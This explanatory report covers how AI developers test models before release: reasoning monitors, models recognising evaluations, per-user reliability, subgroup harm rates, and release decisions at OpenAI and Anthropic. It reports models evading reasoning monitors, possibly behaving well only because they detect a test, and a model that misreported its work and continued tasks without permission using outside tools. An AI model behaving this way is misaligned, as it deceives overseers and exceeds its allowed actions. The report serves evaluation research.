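When checking for dishonest conduct, the grader also reads the reasoning the model writes before its answer. This helps only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to.

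### Models that recognise a test

A test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better than it would in deployment. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised concerns that it might be behaving well to pass.

Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. The copies classified nearly every transcript from conventional tests as a test, but only about one in twenty real conversations. In one group of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's own reasoning contained references to being tested in more than a quarter of cases, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 real conversations. On each measure, the rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

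In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A candidate version normally continues an older model's conversations, and might notice that the earlier replies are unlike its own. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring, because its reasoning mentioned being tested in 2.7 replies per 100,000 in simulation and 2.2 per 100,000 in use. Neither figure includes cases where the model suspected a test but did not mention it in its reasoning.

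### Why one average can hide a risk

A forecast for all users may be wrong for an individual user. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a claim about reliability should state whose use it covers. For example, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of a person's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the model will fail on about 13% of that person's questions. With the proportions reversed, it will fail on about 41%.

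A model's performance can also depend on how a prompt is written. Zhao cites a study in which changing only the format of a prompt altered one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This gives simulated deployment an advantage, because it uses messages as people wrote them.

An average can also improve while a vulnerable group becomes less safe. Suppose 1% of conversations are with people in a mental health crisis, and an update changes the rate of harmful replies as follows:

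| Conversations | Share of use | Old version, per 100,000 replies | New version, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 99% | 20 | 10 |
| With people in crisis | 1% | 100 | 500 |
| All | 100% | 20.8 | 14.9 |

The overall rate falls by more than a quarter, but the risk to people in crisis becomes five times as high. The developer has to estimate the rate for that group separately to notice the increase. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would include about 2,000 from people in crisis, which is enough to detect a change this large but too few to detect a much rarer harm.

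Zhao would also require the upper confidence limit to meet the target, not just the estimate. In an invented example, a customer support model is allowed to give seriously wrong answers in at most 2.5% of conversations. Testers estimate the rate at 1.8%, but the 95% upper limit is 2.9%, so they don't accept the model. Zhao's paper is a research proposal, and nobody has yet tested the full method.

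### A failed test and a fixed wait

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. The model could complete harder tasks without help than earlier models could, but Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

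The alignment tests were meant to measure how well the model follows people's wishes, and OpenAI treated the regressions as more important than the gain in ability. This decision was easier than one about an urgent repair because, as far as these reports show, the new model was meant to do more, and keeping the old one did not prolong a known danger that the new one would have fixed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will instead wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of its most capable) to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new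 frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) quote Amodei calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". This describes a way to slow research rather than a test with a required result. Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They expect the effect to be small because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

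Anthropic could still gather safety evidence during the wait by testing the model. For example, it could simulate how the model would handle recent tasks from the company's researchers, much as Williams and colleagues did with Codex. If the model had no serious failures in 100,000 independent tasks, Anthropic could rule out serious failure rates above about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, provided that the simulated tools were realistic and the graders missed nothing. If a serious failure appeared on the last day, Anthropic would need to extend the wait to investigate it.
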